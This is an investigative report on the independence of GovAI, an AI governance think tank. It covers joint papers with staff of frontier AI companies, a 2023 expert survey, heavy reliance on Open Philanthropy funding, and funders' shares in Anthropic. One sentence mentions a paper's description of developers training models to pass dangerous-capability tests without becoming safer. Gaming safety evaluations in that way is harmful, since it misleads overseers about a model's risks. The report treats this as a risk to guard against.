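Even a low share of fellows joining AI companies would leave some doubt, because people can be influenced by jobs they never get. If half the fellows applied to Anthropic and it hired two, a list of where fellows went would show only those two, even though half the group had a reason to please the company. GovAI would therefore need to ask fellows where they applied as well as where they went.

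## What has GovAI written together with company employees?

From January 2023 to December 2025, GovAI researchers wrote at least eight papers with people who worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic at the time. That is 9% of the 88 titles GovAI lists as publications for those years, and the true share is probably higher. Company staff have also commented on drafts, spoken at GovAI's events and answered its surveys.

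### The count

A paper counts if at least one author had a job or a second affiliation at one of the three companies around the time it came out, according to the paper itself or to the affiliation the author listed on other work from the same period. Contractors and former employees do not count. Blog posts, opinion articles and replies to government consultations, which GovAI lists separately, do not count either.

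| GovAI's list | Papers | With an author at a frontier developer | Others with incomplete author lists | With an author at Microsoft or GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 to March 2024 | 37 | At least 5 (14%) | 3 | At least 1 |
| 2024 | 29 | At least 3 (10%) | 6 | None identified |
| 2025 | 28 | At least 1 (4%) | 6 | At least 1 |

Six papers appear on both of the first two lists. One of the six is a joint paper, so the rows add up to nine rather than eight.

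These figures are minimums because GovAI often lists only the first few authors and does not give their employers. If every paper with an incomplete author list had a company author, the total would be 23 of 88, or 26%. The apparent fall from five papers to one is therefore poor evidence that joint work is ending. GovAI usually publishes each year's list early the following year, so there is no list for 2026 yet.

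Some cases depend on who counts as a company employee. Andrew Trask has worked at DeepMind, but in spring 2023 he listed his affiliations as Oxford and OpenMined, a nonprofit, so a paper on privacy technology that he wrote with GovAI staff that year does not count.

Microsoft has its own column because it is both an AI company and a large investor in OpenAI. Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz co-wrote GovAI's main paper on regulation. Peter Cihon of GitHub was first author of a 2025 paper on measuring the autonomy of AI agents.

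The joint papers have been prominent despite their small number. GovAI's three reports highlight 14 pieces of research, and at least three (21%) had authors at frontier developers.

### Who led the papers

GovAI counts everything its researchers "authored or contributed to", so its lists mix its own projects with ones that a company led.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which argues for regulating the most capable AI models, is the nearest thing to a GovAI project with company coauthors. Calling it a GovAI paper is fair but understates OpenAI's role. Both corresponding authors, Markus Anderljung of GovAI and the economist Anton Korinek, had GovAI affiliations. But only three people received the paper's highest level of credit, which covers writing and research as well as setting the direction. They were Anderljung and two OpenAI employees, Jade Leung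 and Cullen O'Keefe, who both had earlier ties to GovAI.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) explains how developers should test models for dangerous abilities. Google DeepMind led the work, and ten of the authors worked there, including Allan Dafoe, who was still on GovAI's advisory board. GovAI's director, Ben Garfinkel, and Anderljung were the only authors from GovAI. This paper is the only one of the four compared below that has an author from Anthropic.

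OpenAI and GovAI shared leadership more evenly on *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which examines how governments could use control over AI chips to govern AI. Sastry, the first author, worked at OpenAI, and Heim, the second, worked at GovAI. Three of the eight primary authors came from each organization.

OpenAI employees Tyna Eloundou and Pamela Mishkin wrote *GPTs are GPTs* (2023) with Sam Manning and Daniel Rock. It estimated how much of the work in different American jobs could be sped up by large language models. GovAI hired Manning in 2023 as its first staff researcher on automation and work. GovAI left the study out of its list for that year but included it in the list for 2024, so it may have acquired the project by hiring him. In 2025, the same four authors extended the study to whole companies with Benjamin Labaschin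 as first author.

| Paper | Authors | At frontier developers | At GovAI | First author's employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues | 24 | 6 | 4 | GovAI |
| Shevlane and colleagues | 21 | 13 | 2 | Google DeepMind |
| Sastry and colleagues | 19 | 5 | 4 | OpenAI |
| *GPTs are GPTs* | 4 | At least 2 | 1, by 2024 | OpenAI |

Two more of the eight papers had a first author at a company. Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind led one on international institutions for AI, and Sarah Shoker of OpenAI led one on building trust between states. That makes five of eight, but the true share led by company employees is probably lower, because GovAI sometimes prints only the first author's name, and this count misses papers with a company employee further down the list.

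Still, GovAI has often done joint work by joining a company's paper. It gets a chance to improve the text before publication, though the author list doesn't show how much it changed. The company gets an independent think tank's name on the front page.

### What the papers asked of the companies

Anderljung and colleagues argued that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough. They wanted governments to set safety standards, require developers to register and report on their work, and enforce compliance. A regulator might fine companies that broke the rules and require a licence to release a frontier model widely, and perhaps even to develop one. Developers would have to assess a model's risks before release, let outside experts examine it, and keep watching for new dangers afterwards.

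These rules would bind OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose employees helped write the proposal. A development licence would be particularly intrusive because a regulator could stop a company before it trained the model.

However, the paper reserved licences for the riskiest activities and warned that requiring them for 2023 models could be excessive. It also suggested exempting models trained with fewer than about 10^26 computing operations. Companies would therefore face the milder measures sooner, while licensing, the toughest measure, might come later.

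Licences could also benefit the companies that get them by keeping competitors out, as critics of such schemes say. The paper listed the centralisation of power among the risks of regulation, and proposed subsidies to help smaller developers comply. It also warned that rules based on private-sector expertise could become biased towards industry. To limit that, it suggested a waiting period before former regulators could work for the companies they had regulated, and detailed input from academics and civil society before governments carried out any of its proposals. The warning about bias applies to the paper too, since three of its six lead authors worked at frontier developers.

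Shevlane and colleagues asked developers to test whether a model could do something very harmful, such as help to build a weapon, and whether it is inclined to use such abilities harmfully. If the results were worrying enough, they wrote, the developer should delay or pause training. They also said that developers should give outside researchers access to their models, and that governments could make external audits compulsory.

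The paper uses firmer wording for voluntary action than for law. It lists four things that frontier developers "should" do and four others that policymakers "could" do. It also gives companies a large role in designing the rules, by recommending that they educate policymakers and help set standards.

On the other hand, the paper openly describes how a developer could cheat by training a model to pass the tests without making it safer, and compares this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. The authors also drew on knowledge that an outsider might lack. A footnote advises developers to have other useful jobs ready for their computers, so that pausing a training run does not leave expensive machines idle. This is a small point, but the cost of an idle data centre could persuade a manager not to pause.

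Sastry and colleagues considered more far-reaching measures but recommended less, describing 12 ways of using computing power to govern AI without prescribing any of them. Some would require a developer to report how much computing power it used for training, or to get other parties' consent before beginning a risky training run. Others, such as a joint AI megaproject, might suit a large developer.

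The paper recommends safeguards, including leaving small-scale computing out of any controls. That exemption would put most of the burden on organisations like OpenAI, which we wouldn't expect from a paper written to protect OpenAI.

With the labour studies, the main concern is the evidence rather than any rule. OpenAI sells large language models, and its employees were measuring how much work such models could affect. In its summary of the 2025 extension, GovAI reports that language models could directly affect an average of 17% of the tasks in an American company's workforce, rising to 47% if the company built them into some of its software. It adds that this could bring significant productivity gains.

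A high estimate would help OpenAI's sales team, but it could also alarm workers and lead to calls for regulation. The extension takes its scores for each occupation from the earlier study, so any bias in those scores would carry over. Independent researchers could check for such bias by rating a sample of the tasks again.

### What the authors disclosed

The policy papers by Anderljung and colleagues and by Sastry and colleagues list every author's affiliation. Both say that individual authors may not agree with every claim and that their employers may not endorse the paper. Anderljung and colleagues also disclosed that Yonadav Shavit, whose only listed affiliation was Harvard, had worked on the paper as an independent contractor for OpenAI. The authorship notes do not mention shares, which employees of AI companies often hold and which can matter more than a job title.

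These disclaimers are honest, but they make it hard to tell which authors hold which views. Anderljung and colleagues reported one disagreement, over the definition of frontier AI. The paper defined it as models that could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Some authors preferred a definition that would cover any attempt to advance AI's general abilities, which would spare regulators from judging the danger first. The paper does not name those authors, so readers can't tell whether the company employees were all on the same side.

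Sastry and colleagues disagreed more widely, writing that they "vary significantly in their views" on which of the 12 mechanisms would be desirable, if any. The paper is therefore not evidence that OpenAI or GovAI supports, say, an international registry of AI chips. A list of which authors backed which measures would have been more useful, though some company employees might then have felt unable to sign.

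Shevlane and colleagues gave their affiliations on the first page, but they did not say there or in the acknowledgements whether they disagreed. A reader will probably assume that GovAI's director supported the whole paper.

GovAI's annual reports do not show the labour studies' connection to OpenAI. The 2025 report presents the extension as a highlight and names all five authors, but does not mention the company.

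### Company staff as reviewers and speakers

People can also influence a paper without being authors. No Anthropic employee was an author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, but Anderljung and colleagues thanked Jack Clark, who worked there, for feedback or ideas. They also thanked Dafoe and Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind, and Helen Toner, who was then a director of OpenAI and a member of GovAI's advisory board. Readers can't tell what changes, if any, these people asked for.

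Companies also take part in GovAI's events. In November 2024, GovAI and the UK AI Security Institute held a conference on safety frameworks for 100 people from academia, civil society and the companies that had promised to write such frameworks. A year later, Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind, Nitarshan Rajkumar of Anthropic and a British minister were among the speakers at a GovAI event in London. It makes sense to include the people who have to apply safety frameworks in discussions about them, and speaking at an event gives a company much less influence over GovAI's conclusions than helping to write a paper does.

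### The 2023 survey

Company employees had a more important role in a survey that had no company authors. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) asked experts whether they agreed with 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. The survey used "AGI labs" to mean companies trying to build AGI, as well as Microsoft and Meta.

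All seven authors were at GovAI. They invited 92 experts and received 51 responses, 25 of them from people at the labs. Of the 33 respondents who agreed to be named, 11 gave Google DeepMind as their employer, one gave Anthropic and none gave OpenAI. Most of the 18 anonymous respondents were therefore probably lab employees.

The survey found what looked like a strong consensus. On average, 85% of respondents agreed with each statement, and 98% agreed with each of the most popular practices, such as assessing risks before releasing a model and paying for outside audits.

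The 98% agreement did not depend on the lab employees' answers. Of the 51 respondents, 50 agreed and 25 worked at labs, so at least 25 of the other 26 agreed.

Respondents rated each statement from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The make-up of the sample matters more for the detailed results than for the headline finding, because the three groups gave noticeably different answers to some statements.

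| Statement | Labs | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average for all 50 statements | 1.54 | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| Tell a suitable state body before releasing a powerful model | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Tell people whom the model will harm | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Let other labs' researchers examine it before release | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Let independent researchers use released models | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

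Overall, lab employees agreed with the statements more than the other groups did, and the difference was statistically significant. But they were less supportive of telling governments about a release and of pausing development when a model showed dangerous abilities. On pausing, they scored 1.4, compared with 1.9 for everyone else. The differences on individual statements were not statistically significant, and the survey included only 13 academics and 13 people from civil society, so these differences are only suggestive.

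If the hints are right, having so many lab employees in the sample made notifying the state look less popular than it was among the other experts. Its published average was 0.9, while the academic and civil society scores average about 1.25.

The wording also made it easy to agree. Schuett and colleagues suspected that agreement was higher because the statements were abstract, and the statements did not say when a company should adopt each practice. A lab employee could support outside audits without accepting a particular auditor, deadline or power to stop a release. Some statements were also based on what labs were already doing or planning to do, so some company respondents were in effect approving their employers' existing policies.

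The list also included a chief risk officer, a board risk committee and an internal audit team, none of which the labs appeared to have. Those ideas still scored between 1.3 and 1.4.

A bigger limitation is that the choice of experts was probably biased towards people the authors knew, as they acknowledged. They also said they could have included specialists from fields such as aviation and nuclear safety. At least eight of the 33 named respondents had been GovAI staff, visitors, affiliates or advisers, or later joined its board. Two more worked at Open Philanthropy. The survey is therefore good evidence of what GovAI's professional circle, including company staff, thought in 2023, but weaker evidence of the views of experts in general.

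GovAI took some sensible precautions. It published the survey's code and analysis plan, and respondents did not see the paper before publication, so the companies could not use them to soften it.

Anderljung and colleagues soon cited the survey repeatedly in another paper to support the safety standards they proposed. Two of the paper's 24 authors had helped to run the survey and at least seven had answered it, including two from Google DeepMind. The footnotes give the number of respondents, but leave out this overlap and the fact that about half the respondents worked at the labs. Someone who read both papers could easily mistake the survey for outside support.

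## How much does GovAI depend on Open Philanthropy?

Open Philanthropy probably paid for about 60% of GovAI's work from 2023 to 2025, though 50% to 70% is plausible. GovAI twice promised to diversify its funding, but there is little sign that its reliance on Open Philanthropy has fallen. Most of the money was general support, which lets GovAI choose what to study but still lets the funder influence how large GovAI can be.

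### The grants

Open Philanthropy's database lists ten awards to GovAI up to February 2025, and two more followed that spring. Open Philanthropy recommends grants, and Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, pays for most of them.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | $450,000 | General support |
| December 2021 | $2,537,600 over two years | Building the field of AI governance |
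| September 2022 | $50,532 | Workshop on computing power |
| September 2022 | $19,200 | Research assistant |
| May 2023 | $3,000,000 | General support |
| October 2024 | $2,500,000 | General support |
| November 2024 | $600,000 | General support |
| November 2024 | $400,000 over two years | General support |
| February 2025 | $2,995,207 | General support |
| February 2025 | $441,613 | Building the field of AI governance |
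| May 2025 | Unknown | Unknown |
| June 2025 | $2,800,000 | General support |

The known amounts total $15.8 million. The true total is higher because they exclude the May award, which Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* mentions without giving its size. There may also be awards from 2026. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)* shows nothing from Open Philanthropy after June 2025, but the site copies funders' records and may be out of date.

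Open Philanthropy seems to have promised at least half of its May 2023 award in 2024, so the dates in the table can be misleading. It updated the award to $1.5 million in March 2024, and after another update that July, Good Ventures listed it as $3 million.

The early awards are also easy to miss in charity accounts because GovAI had no legal entity of its own to receive them. Open Philanthropy sent the 2020 award through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that helps university research groups. It says it sent the December 2021 award through the Centre for Effective Altruism.

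### The share of GovAI's spending

GovAI's spending tripled from 2023 to 2025. The simplest way to estimate its dependence is to divide each year's awards by that year's spending.

| Year | GovAI's spending | Awards, by listed date | Share | Share if $1.5 million moves from 2023 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $3.9 million | $3.0 million | 77% | 38% |
| 2024 | $6.07 million | $3.5 million | 58% | 82% |
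| 2025 | $11.9 million | $6.24 million, plus the May award | 52% | 52% |
| All three | $21.87 million | $12.74 million, plus the May award | 58% | 58% |

The yearly figures don't show a real trend in GovAI's reliance on Open Philanthropy, because a few large awards dominate each year and GovAI doesn't necessarily spend them in the year they are made. By the listed dates, Open Philanthropy's share of GovAI's funding fell steadily, but if the $1.5 million increase belongs in 2024, the share more than doubled before falling again.

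The three-year figure of 58% is more reliable, since moving money between those years doesn't change it. But it leaves out the second year of the December 2021 award, about $1.3 million that would have helped pay for 2023. Adding that would raise the share to 64%, and adding the May 2025 award would raise it further. GovAI may also have kept some of the June 2025 award for 2026, which would lower the share.

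The figure for 2025 alone depends heavily on what we count.

| What counts towards 2025 | Amount | Share of 2025 spending |
|---|---|---|
| The three 2025 awards of known size | $6.24 million | 52% |
| The same, if the two February entries overlap | $5.80 million | 49% |
| The same three, with half the June award kept for 2026 | $4.84 million | 41% |
| The same three, plus $1 million for May as an illustration | $7.24 million | 61% |
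| The same three, plus everything from October and November 2024 | $9.74 million | 82% |

Open Philanthropy's February entries probably don't overlap, since they have different purposes. Longterm Wiki's copy of the funder's description presents the smaller award, of $441,613, as a successor to the field-building grant of December 2021, while the larger one followed the general support of November 2024. An overlap is still possible because the larger entry combines two grants, according to Longterm Wiki's *GovAI — General Support (February 2025)*, and one of them could be the $441,613 award.

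The last row of the table deserves more weight than it might seem to, because an award made in October or November can pay for only a few weeks of that year's work. Much of the $3.5 million from late 2024 therefore probably went on salaries and rent in 2025. But Open Philanthropy spread $400,000 of it over two years, so 82% is too high unless the missing May award was large.

GovAI's own statements are consistent with an estimate of around 60%. It had already said that most of its money came from Open Philanthropy, and in its report for 2023 it said it expected the funder's new two-year commitment to cover most of its expenses even as it grew. The awards from October 2024 onwards may be instalments of that commitment. If so, Open Philanthropy made one big decision about GovAI in 2024 rather than a new one every few months.

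GovAI's American tax returns could settle some of this, because charities of its size file a public return each year showing their income, spending and reserves. Its 2024 return would cover only part of that year's activity, since Effective Ventures handled GovAI's money until the two separated. The 2025 return would be the first to cover a full year, but even that may not name the donors, because charities like GovAI can usually leave names out of the public copy.

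GovAI has also had its 2024 accounts audited, its first audit as a separate organisation. But auditors check whether accounts are accurate, and an organisation with accurate accounts can still depend on a single donor.

### The other funders

GovAI names its main funders each year but rarely says how much each one gave.

| Funder | Known support |
|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Over $600,000 by July 2022, $116,000 in early 2023 and up to $756,000 in 2025 |
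| Effective Altruism Funds | Over $170,000 by July 2022 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Named in 2024 and 2025, without amounts |
| Waking Up Foundation | Named in 2023 and 2024, without amounts |
| Fickel Family Foundation | Named in 2023, without an amount |
| Frank Batten IV | Named in 2024, without an amount |
| Anonymous large donors | One in 2023 and several in 2024, without amounts |
| Small donors | Over $100,000 in 2023, and an unknown amount since |

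Open Philanthropy had given GovAI nearly $3 million by July 2022, according to the EA Forum entry on GovAI. That was about 79% of what GovAI had received from the three funders listed there. The percentage would be lower if the entry included every donor.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from a few wealthy donors, chiefly Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Longterm Wiki lists Tallinn as the source of the 2025 grant. Its page *General Support of Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)* also lists him as the source of the 2023 grant, though the website marks that entry as needing attention.

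Of the $756,000 grant in 2025, $60,000 was an ordinary donation and $696,000 was a matching pledge, which usually pays out only if other donors give too. The pledge gives GovAI a reason to look for new donors, but GovAI may not have received the full amount. Even the full $756,000 would have been about 6% of GovAI's spending that year, and Open Philanthropy's three known awards were together worth eight times as much.

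Small donors matter even less to the budget. In 2023, GovAI drew on $4.2 million in donations, of which about $100,000, or about 2%, came from small donors. A thousand people giving $100 each would be good evidence of public support, but their donations would cover less than two weeks of spending at the 2023 rate.

The anonymous donors are harder to assess because an outsider can't check whether they have ties to an AI company or to GovAI's other funders. They may have ordinary reasons for wanting privacy, and GovAI presumably knows who they are. A total for all anonymous gifts would at least show whether the gifts are large enough to matter.

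### The promise to diversify

GovAI acknowledged in its report for 2023 that it had relied on a small number of main funders, and committed to finding more. It argued that a wider range of supporters would make it more resilient, and expected to hire a full-time fundraiser in 2024.

A year later, GovAI again said it was committed to diversifying its funding. It expected to hire a professional fundraiser in 2025, which suggests that it had not made the hire it planned for 2024.

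GovAI's report for 2025 does not repeat the promise, and its plans for 2026 mention neither diversification nor a fundraiser. The report lists 11 new operations staff, none with a fundraising title, though the list may be incomplete. GovAI did give donors a new email address that begins with "development", the usual word for fundraising among nonprofits. It also invited people with fundraising experience to apply for its 2026 summer fellowship, but the aim was to train them for the field, not to fill a job at GovAI.

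In its report for 2024, GovAI named four large donors and mentioned several anonymous ones. Its report for 2025 named only three organisations: Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview. It also thanked many people who had given through two donation websites. It did not mention the Waking Up Foundation or Batten, though they may still have given in 2025 or may be giving again now.

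Other donors seem to have given GovAI far more than they used to. If Open Philanthropy paid for 60% of GovAI's work in 2025, GovAI raised about $4.8 million from other sources, more than its entire budget for 2023. Its reliance on Open Philanthropy stayed high because Open Philanthropy's grants grew too. GovAI could have reduced that reliance by growing more slowly, but it would have had to turn down money for work it considered urgent.

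Diversifying is also difficult when donors know who the main funder is. Suppose GovAI needs $12 million and a new donor is considering a gift of $500,000. If Coefficient Giving will fill whatever gap is left, the gift will save Coefficient Giving $500,000 rather than pay for extra research at GovAI. Coefficient Giving may then spend that money on a project the donor likes less. A donor who expects this might sensibly choose an institute without a rich backer, and GovAI would stay dependent however good its fundraiser was.

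For a donor who cares about GovAI's independence, replacing $500,000 of Coefficient Giving's money could be worthwhile even if it added nothing to GovAI's budget, because it would make the threat of losing one grant less serious. GovAI has mostly argued for diversification as a way to survive a loss of funding. It could appeal more strongly to some donors by arguing that their money would also give it more freedom to disagree with its main funder.

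### What general support leaves free

A general support grant funds an organisation rather than a particular project. GovAI can spend it on salaries, rent or a paper the funder doesn't know about, and can change its plans halfway through the year.

About 81% of the known money from Open Philanthropy was for general support. Another 19% came from the two field-building awards, which were meant for AI governance research and training people to enter the field. That covers nearly everything GovAI does, so these awards were only slightly more restrictive than general support. The only money for specific purposes funded the workshop and the research assistant, and it made up less than 0.5% of the total.

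Even when a grant is for general support, the recipient may tell the funder how it plans to spend the money. GovAI, for example, told Open Philanthropy that it intended to use the 2020 award for visits by two senior researchers and a postdoc. Such plans are not conditions, but an organisation that keeps ignoring them might find it harder to get its next grant.

GovAI does seem to use its freedom. Open Philanthropy's database lists all ten awards under potential risks from advanced AI, but some of GovAI's recent research has little to do with those risks. In 2025, its researchers helped run a randomised trial of AI tools for legal work, which found productivity gains of 34–140% on most of the tasks. GovAI also planned to study how AI could increase innovation and economic growth. Other donors may have paid for some of this work, but it still suggests that GovAI doesn't limit its research to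 the subject its main funder's grants are listed under.

However, a funder that gives general support has a lot of power over how much GovAI can do. Open Philanthropy could affect whether GovAI employed 20 people or 40 without having an opinion on any particular paper. GovAI's costs have also become harder to cut. It spent about 10% of its budget, or $600,000, on facilities and equipment in 2024, and about 20%, or $2.4 million, in 2025. Some of that was the one-off cost of fitting out the London office, but much of the rest is rent, which GovAI must keep paying even if a grant ends.

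Renewals are the other source of pressure. Open Philanthropy made awards to GovAI in five months between October 2024 and June 2025. A GovAI paper criticising Open Philanthropy in April 2025 would have appeared between the February awards and those in May and June. Nobody would have needed to approve the paper, and there is no evidence that Open Philanthropy would have punished GovAI for it, but the author's managers would have known the dates. The risk would have been smaller if the awards were instalments of money promised in 2024, which is a good reason to prefer long commitments to frequent grants.

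Coefficient Giving can also influence what GovAI's staff do after they leave. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, with a January 2026 deadline, invited academics, nonprofits and others around the world to apply for funding for research, training programmes and general support. Projects had to help reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI. A researcher who leaves GovAI to start a new institute may therefore apply to the same funder. This gives researchers a reason to stay on good terms with Coefficient Giving, even if GovAI has plenty of money.

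The same call for proposals could affect the whole field without pressuring anyone. A researcher who worries most about catastrophic risks can apply, while one who worries most about, say, copyright would have to look elsewhere. After several years, there would be more experts on catastrophic risks for GovAI to hire. GovAI could then choose its topics freely and still choose many that its funder would have picked.

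The European AI & Society Fund (2023), which pools money from 14 foundations and was supporting 30 organisations at the time, argued that philanthropic funding lets policy groups pursue their missions independently of corporate interests. GovAI makes use of this independence when it refuses donations from companies.

Pooling the money also makes groups less dependent on any one foundation, because no foundation decides alone who gets it. But a group that got most of its income from the pooled fund would still have one main funder. GovAI would be safer with several large donors who decided separately and did not all take advice from Coefficient Giving.

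If Coefficient Giving stopped funding GovAI, GovAI would probably shrink rather than close. If it had lost 60% of its income in 2025 and its other donors had kept giving at the same rate, it would have had about $4.8 million a year. That is between its budgets for 2023 and 2024, when it had between 20 and 30 full-time staff. Facilities at their 2025 cost would have taken half of that, so GovAI would have needed to give up office space as well as cut jobs. The cuts would be easier with more notice and larger reserves. In 2023, it drew on only $300,000 more in donations than it spent, less than a month's costs, though it may also have had promised money that it had not yet used.

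## Do GovAI's funders have their own ties to AI companies?

Yes. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, the main donors behind Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both invested in Anthropic in 2021. Open Philanthropy also held a seat on OpenAI's board for about four years. It is much less clear whether these ties have affected GovAI. No public evidence shows that a funder's investment changed a GovAI paper.

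GovAI refuses donations from for-profit organisations, but its funders can still have ties to AI companies, because a shareholder can give as a private person or through a foundation. GovAI also says it will refuse any donation that it believes might compromise the independence or accuracy of its work. However, it makes that judgement itself, and it needs the money.

### The grant to OpenAI

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years. OpenAI was then a nonprofit, and Open Philanthropy received no shares in return. The grant came with a seat on OpenAI's board for Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy. He and one other director were to oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Karnofsky served on the board until 2021, according to Fortune (2025).

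Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote on its grant page that it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. It wanted to be closely involved with one of the few organisations at the front of AI research, and thought OpenAI and DeepMind were the best candidates. It also hoped to improve OpenAI's connections with groups that worried about AI risk, such as the Future of Humanity Institute, which Open Philanthropy already funded and which GovAI joined the following year.

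This reasoning may matter more for GovAI than any investment. A funder that believes in working closely with AI companies will tend to like think tanks that advise them, as GovAI does, even if nobody involved owns shares in those companies.

Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. The disclosure was frank and let readers judge the grant for themselves, but these two advisers still worked for the recipient.

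*An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017) argued that what OpenAI mainly got from Open Philanthropy's grant was an endorsement. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. The endorsement did not last, because Moskovitz later fell out with OpenAI's leaders as OpenAI became more of a business.

### The move to Anthropic

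In 2021, the Amodeis and five other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. At least three people central to Open Philanthropy have had ties to Anthropic.

| Person | Role at Open Philanthropy | Tie to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz | Main donor, with Cari Tuna | Early investor and former non-voting board observer |
| Holden Karnofsky | Co-founder, former chief executive, and director of AI strategy in 2023 | Married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and an employee by February 2025 |
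| Luke Muehlhauser | Senior programme officer for AI governance and policy in 2023 | One of four directors in October 2023 |

Muehlhauser's seat on Anthropic's board is the closest tie to GovAI, because his job at Open Philanthropy covered GovAI's field. If he handled GovAI's grants, as his title suggests, a director of Anthropic was helping to decide how much money GovAI had to study the regulation of companies like Anthropic. Open Philanthropy said he had no financial interest in the company, but a director also owes a company loyalty.

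Karnofsky's new job at Anthropic creates a different overlap. He led the rewriting of the company's safety framework, released in February 2026, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (Transformer is a news site whose main funder is Coefficient Giving.) GovAI's researchers comment on such frameworks, so they may assess the work of a co-founder of their largest funder. There is no sign that Karnofsky still has a say in the funder's grants, but some of the people who do were his colleagues for years.

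### Who owns the shares?

Moskovitz bought his stake in a funding round in which Anthropic raised $124 million. Anthropic announced at the time that Tallinn led the round and that the Center for Emerging Risk Research took part. GovAI has also listed that centre among its main institutional funders. So three of the five funders on GovAI's list have a link to that round, two of them through Moskovitz and Tallinn, who fund them.

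It is unclear how much of Anthropic Tallinn still owns. Moskovitz said in 2023 that he would put any returns from his Anthropic shares back into philanthropy. In early 2025, he and Tuna moved the shares into a nonprofit so that they would not personally profit from selling them, according to a New York Times article quoted at length in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). Their spokesman, Mike Levine, would not say which nonprofit.

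If the nonprofit has nothing to do with AI, the transfer removed most of the financial conflict. But if it is Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, a rise in Anthropic's share price would increase the money available for GovAI and the foundation's other grantees, although nobody would get personally richer.

Bass (2026), a critic writing on social media, claims that Good Ventures does hold the shares. In September 2026, Bass valued them at more than $7.7 billion, up from $500 million about 16 months earlier, and said they made up most of the foundation's portfolio. Bass named METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and the Tarbell Center, which supports journalism about AI, but not GovAI.

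Bass also wrote that METR is on Anthropic's payroll. That doesn't follow, because a foundation that owns shares in a company is separate from it, and Anthropic's managers can't cancel a grant from Good Ventures. The narrower claim about who owns the shares should be checkable, because American private foundations have to list their investments in public tax returns.

### What Politico reported

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* described how Open Philanthropy's money had spread through American AI policy. The article, which does not name GovAI, focused on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit through which Open Philanthropy paid the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators who led the Senate's work on AI legislation each had a Horizon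 fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

Politico also reported that Open Philanthropy had provided almost all the funding for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), with grants of $55 million and $42 million. If CSET still relies on Open Philanthropy, GovAI's board has a link to that funder through Helen Toner, CSET's interim head.

Those funding links are well documented, but Politico's sources disagreed about their effects. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that experts backed by Open Philanthropy would promote a licensing system that only a few companies could cope with, and that this would strengthen existing monopolies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, worried that talk of catastrophe would distract Congress from the problems of AI systems already in use. Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, said that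 congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has policy interests.

Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, replied that it was "misguided" to think that the organisation, its funders or its grantees were acting for financial gain. He argued that rules for the most capable models would burden rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but not start-ups with less dangerous systems.

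Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said his organisation did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. But Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in catastrophic risks. In the same document, Open Philanthropy said it valued ideological diversity and did not expect candidates to hold any particular worldview.

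Raji and Levine could both be right about licences, because a rule can cost a company money and still help it by costing its rivals more. A lot depends on whether a new competitor would need a licence before it could earn anything.

The companies did not agree about licences either. Sam Altman of OpenAI had urged Congress to introduce them, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed them in June 2023 because they looked like "picking winners". Moskovitz's shares were in Anthropic, so a think tank that wanted to please him as an investor had no obvious reason to recommend licences. This is relevant to GovAI because its researchers proposed that governments consider licences in their main paper on regulation, also published in 2023.

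In Britain, the campaign group The Citizens made similar criticisms of the government's Frontier AI Taskforce in October 2023, also without naming GovAI. It cited, among others, David Krueger, an academic on the taskforce who had received $1.25 million from Open Philanthropy and $880,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The group asked why the government had chosen people with this kind of funding rather than experts with a different outlook. The question is reasonable, but The Citizens did not identify a decision that the funding had changed.

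### From a donor's shares to a GovAI paper

A donor's shares would bias GovAI's research only if the donor wanted them to rise in value and made grants with that in mind, and if those grants influenced GovAI's conclusions.

Both Moskovitz and Tallinn have owned shares in Anthropic, but their public statements don't suggest that a higher share price is their main concern. As Anthropic went public in November 2026, Moskovitz told the New York Times that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down. Public statements are weak evidence of motives, but an investor trying to push up the price would have been unlikely to say this that day. Tallinn signed an open letter in March 2023 that asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months.

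A donor could want AI development to slow down and also want Anthropic to stay ahead of less careful companies. Staying ahead would probably raise the value of Anthropic's shares, but a donor could want it for reasons unrelated to profit, and giving the shares away would not remove that preference.

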